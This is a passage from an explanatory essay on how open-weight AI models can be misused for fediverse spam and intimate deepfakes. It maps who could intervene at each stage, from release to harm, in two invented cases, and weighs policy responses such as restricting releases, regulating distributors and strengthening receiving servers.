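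*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that this independence has limits. Running open-weight models at scale takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford and that is mostly in large data centres, so governments could intervene where people get access to it.

That argument is good for the largest models, or for someone who wants to run thousands of agents at once, but it is much weaker for spam, because a spammer would run out of accounts long before running out of computing power. The most common models on the machines SentinelLABS found had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and people had compressed most of the models to fit on ordinary computers. If a home computer with such a model writes 50 tokens a second, it could produce a post of 110 tokens, about 80 words, every 2.2 seconds, or roughly 39,000 posts a day.

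### A spam campaign and an intimate deepfake

The table shows each step in two invented cases, from the model's release to the harm. In one, a man uses an open-weight model to advertise a fake investment site on the fediverse. In the other, a colleague of Carla's uses an open-weight image model to make the fake picture of her.

| Point | Who could stop the spam | Who could stop the deepfake |
|---|---|---|
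| Release | The developer, though older models can also write advertisements | The developer, by keeping nude images out of the training data, though others may add them later |
| Distribution | Hardly anyone, because an ordinary unaltered model is enough | A hosting site that removes models of real people; an app store that removes "undressing" apps |
| Generation | A cloud company, if he rents a machine; nobody, if he uses his own | The same |
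| Publication | The operator of the server where he opens accounts | The operator of the server where the colleague posts it |
| Spread | Each receiving operator, with filters, limits or a block | Each operator who has a copy, but only for that copy |
| Result | The companies that host the investment site or process its payments | Police and courts, if they can identify the colleague |

Operators have their best chance against the spammer when he opens his accounts and when his messages arrive. A captcha and an attentive moderator can keep him off a well-run server, so he will probably look for a neglected one. A shared warning can then help the operators receiving his messages limit that server, and a cap on the number of people mentioned in a message can catch some of the spam even without a warning. He also has to lead people to his investment site, so the companies that handle its domain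 and payments can act too.

A spammer who relies on a company's service is easier to restrain than one who runs agents on their own computer, because the company can change the service. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands that emailed strangers to ask for donations or paid work. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 40 such emails in a week. The company's founder apologised, added a way to unsubscribe and said the company was reviewing its sending limits.

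The best chance to protect Carla comes before the picture exists. If her colleague has to find a suitable model, collect photographs and learn to use the software, he may never make it. A hosting site or an app store can add that much difficulty for many people at once, although a determined person will get past it. Once her colleague has posted the picture, Carla may have to get it removed server by server.

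Operators could reduce this work by sharing a digital fingerprint of the picture. Software on each server could then find and refuse matching copies without anyone else having to look at them. Because the fingerprint identifies a file instead of a domain, this would work even when the picture came from a respectable server. It would not work on servers that did not check the shared fingerprints, or before somebody had found and reported the first copy.

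Partial success also helps Carla much less than it helps against spam. If operators stop 95% of 10,000 spam messages, the spammer reaches 500 people and probably earns about a twentieth of what he expected. If they delete 95% of 300 copies of the picture, 15 remain, and any one of them could harm her if her employer finds it.

### Three conclusions about policy

One possible conclusion is that developers should release fewer models, or wait longer before releasing them, because every later measure leaves gaps. This argument is weakest on how much harm a new release adds. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites 2024 work that found only thin evidence of added risk for the most discussed kinds of misuse. That finding doesn't show that the risk is low, and the work predates campaigns in which agents handle every stage. But for spam on federated networks, there is still no traced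 case.

The argument for restricting release would be much stronger if investigators traced a series of incidents to newly released models and found that older models could not have been used in the same way. For deepfakes, researchers would need to know whether the total number of victims rises after a new image model appears. The surge in celebrity models after Flux came out suggests that it might, but does not prove it.

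Governments could also regulate the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them, which are few enough to supervise. But users can move their models elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's ban. Researchers could test whether such a ban works by counting the deepfakes that victims report to platforms in the six months before and after it. A lasting fall across all platforms would favour regulating distributors. If reports fell on one platform but rose by as much on another, the ban would have accomplished little.

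People who would rather strengthen the receiving communities can point out that moderators do not need to know where a post came from. Their approach also works against human spammers and copied propaganda, which restrictions on models would not affect. But it adds work for volunteers who are already tired, and it does not help Carla until the picture is online.

This approach would be the easiest of the three to test. IFTAS could offer a new spam tool to a randomly chosen half of the servers that want it, then compare how much spam reaches members on each half over three months. It would also have to track total spam across both halves, because spammers might move to the servers without the tool, making the tool look more useful than it was.

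The evidence so far favours different responses to spam and intimate deepfakes. For spam, spending money on neglected servers and shared defences would probably help more than restricting models, since small models that people already have can write it well enough and most effective defences don't depend on how a message was written. For intimate deepfakes, defences on receiving servers come too late to prevent the harm, so distributors have to do more to prevent it, and developers of image models have a stronger reason to take precautions before releasing the weights.
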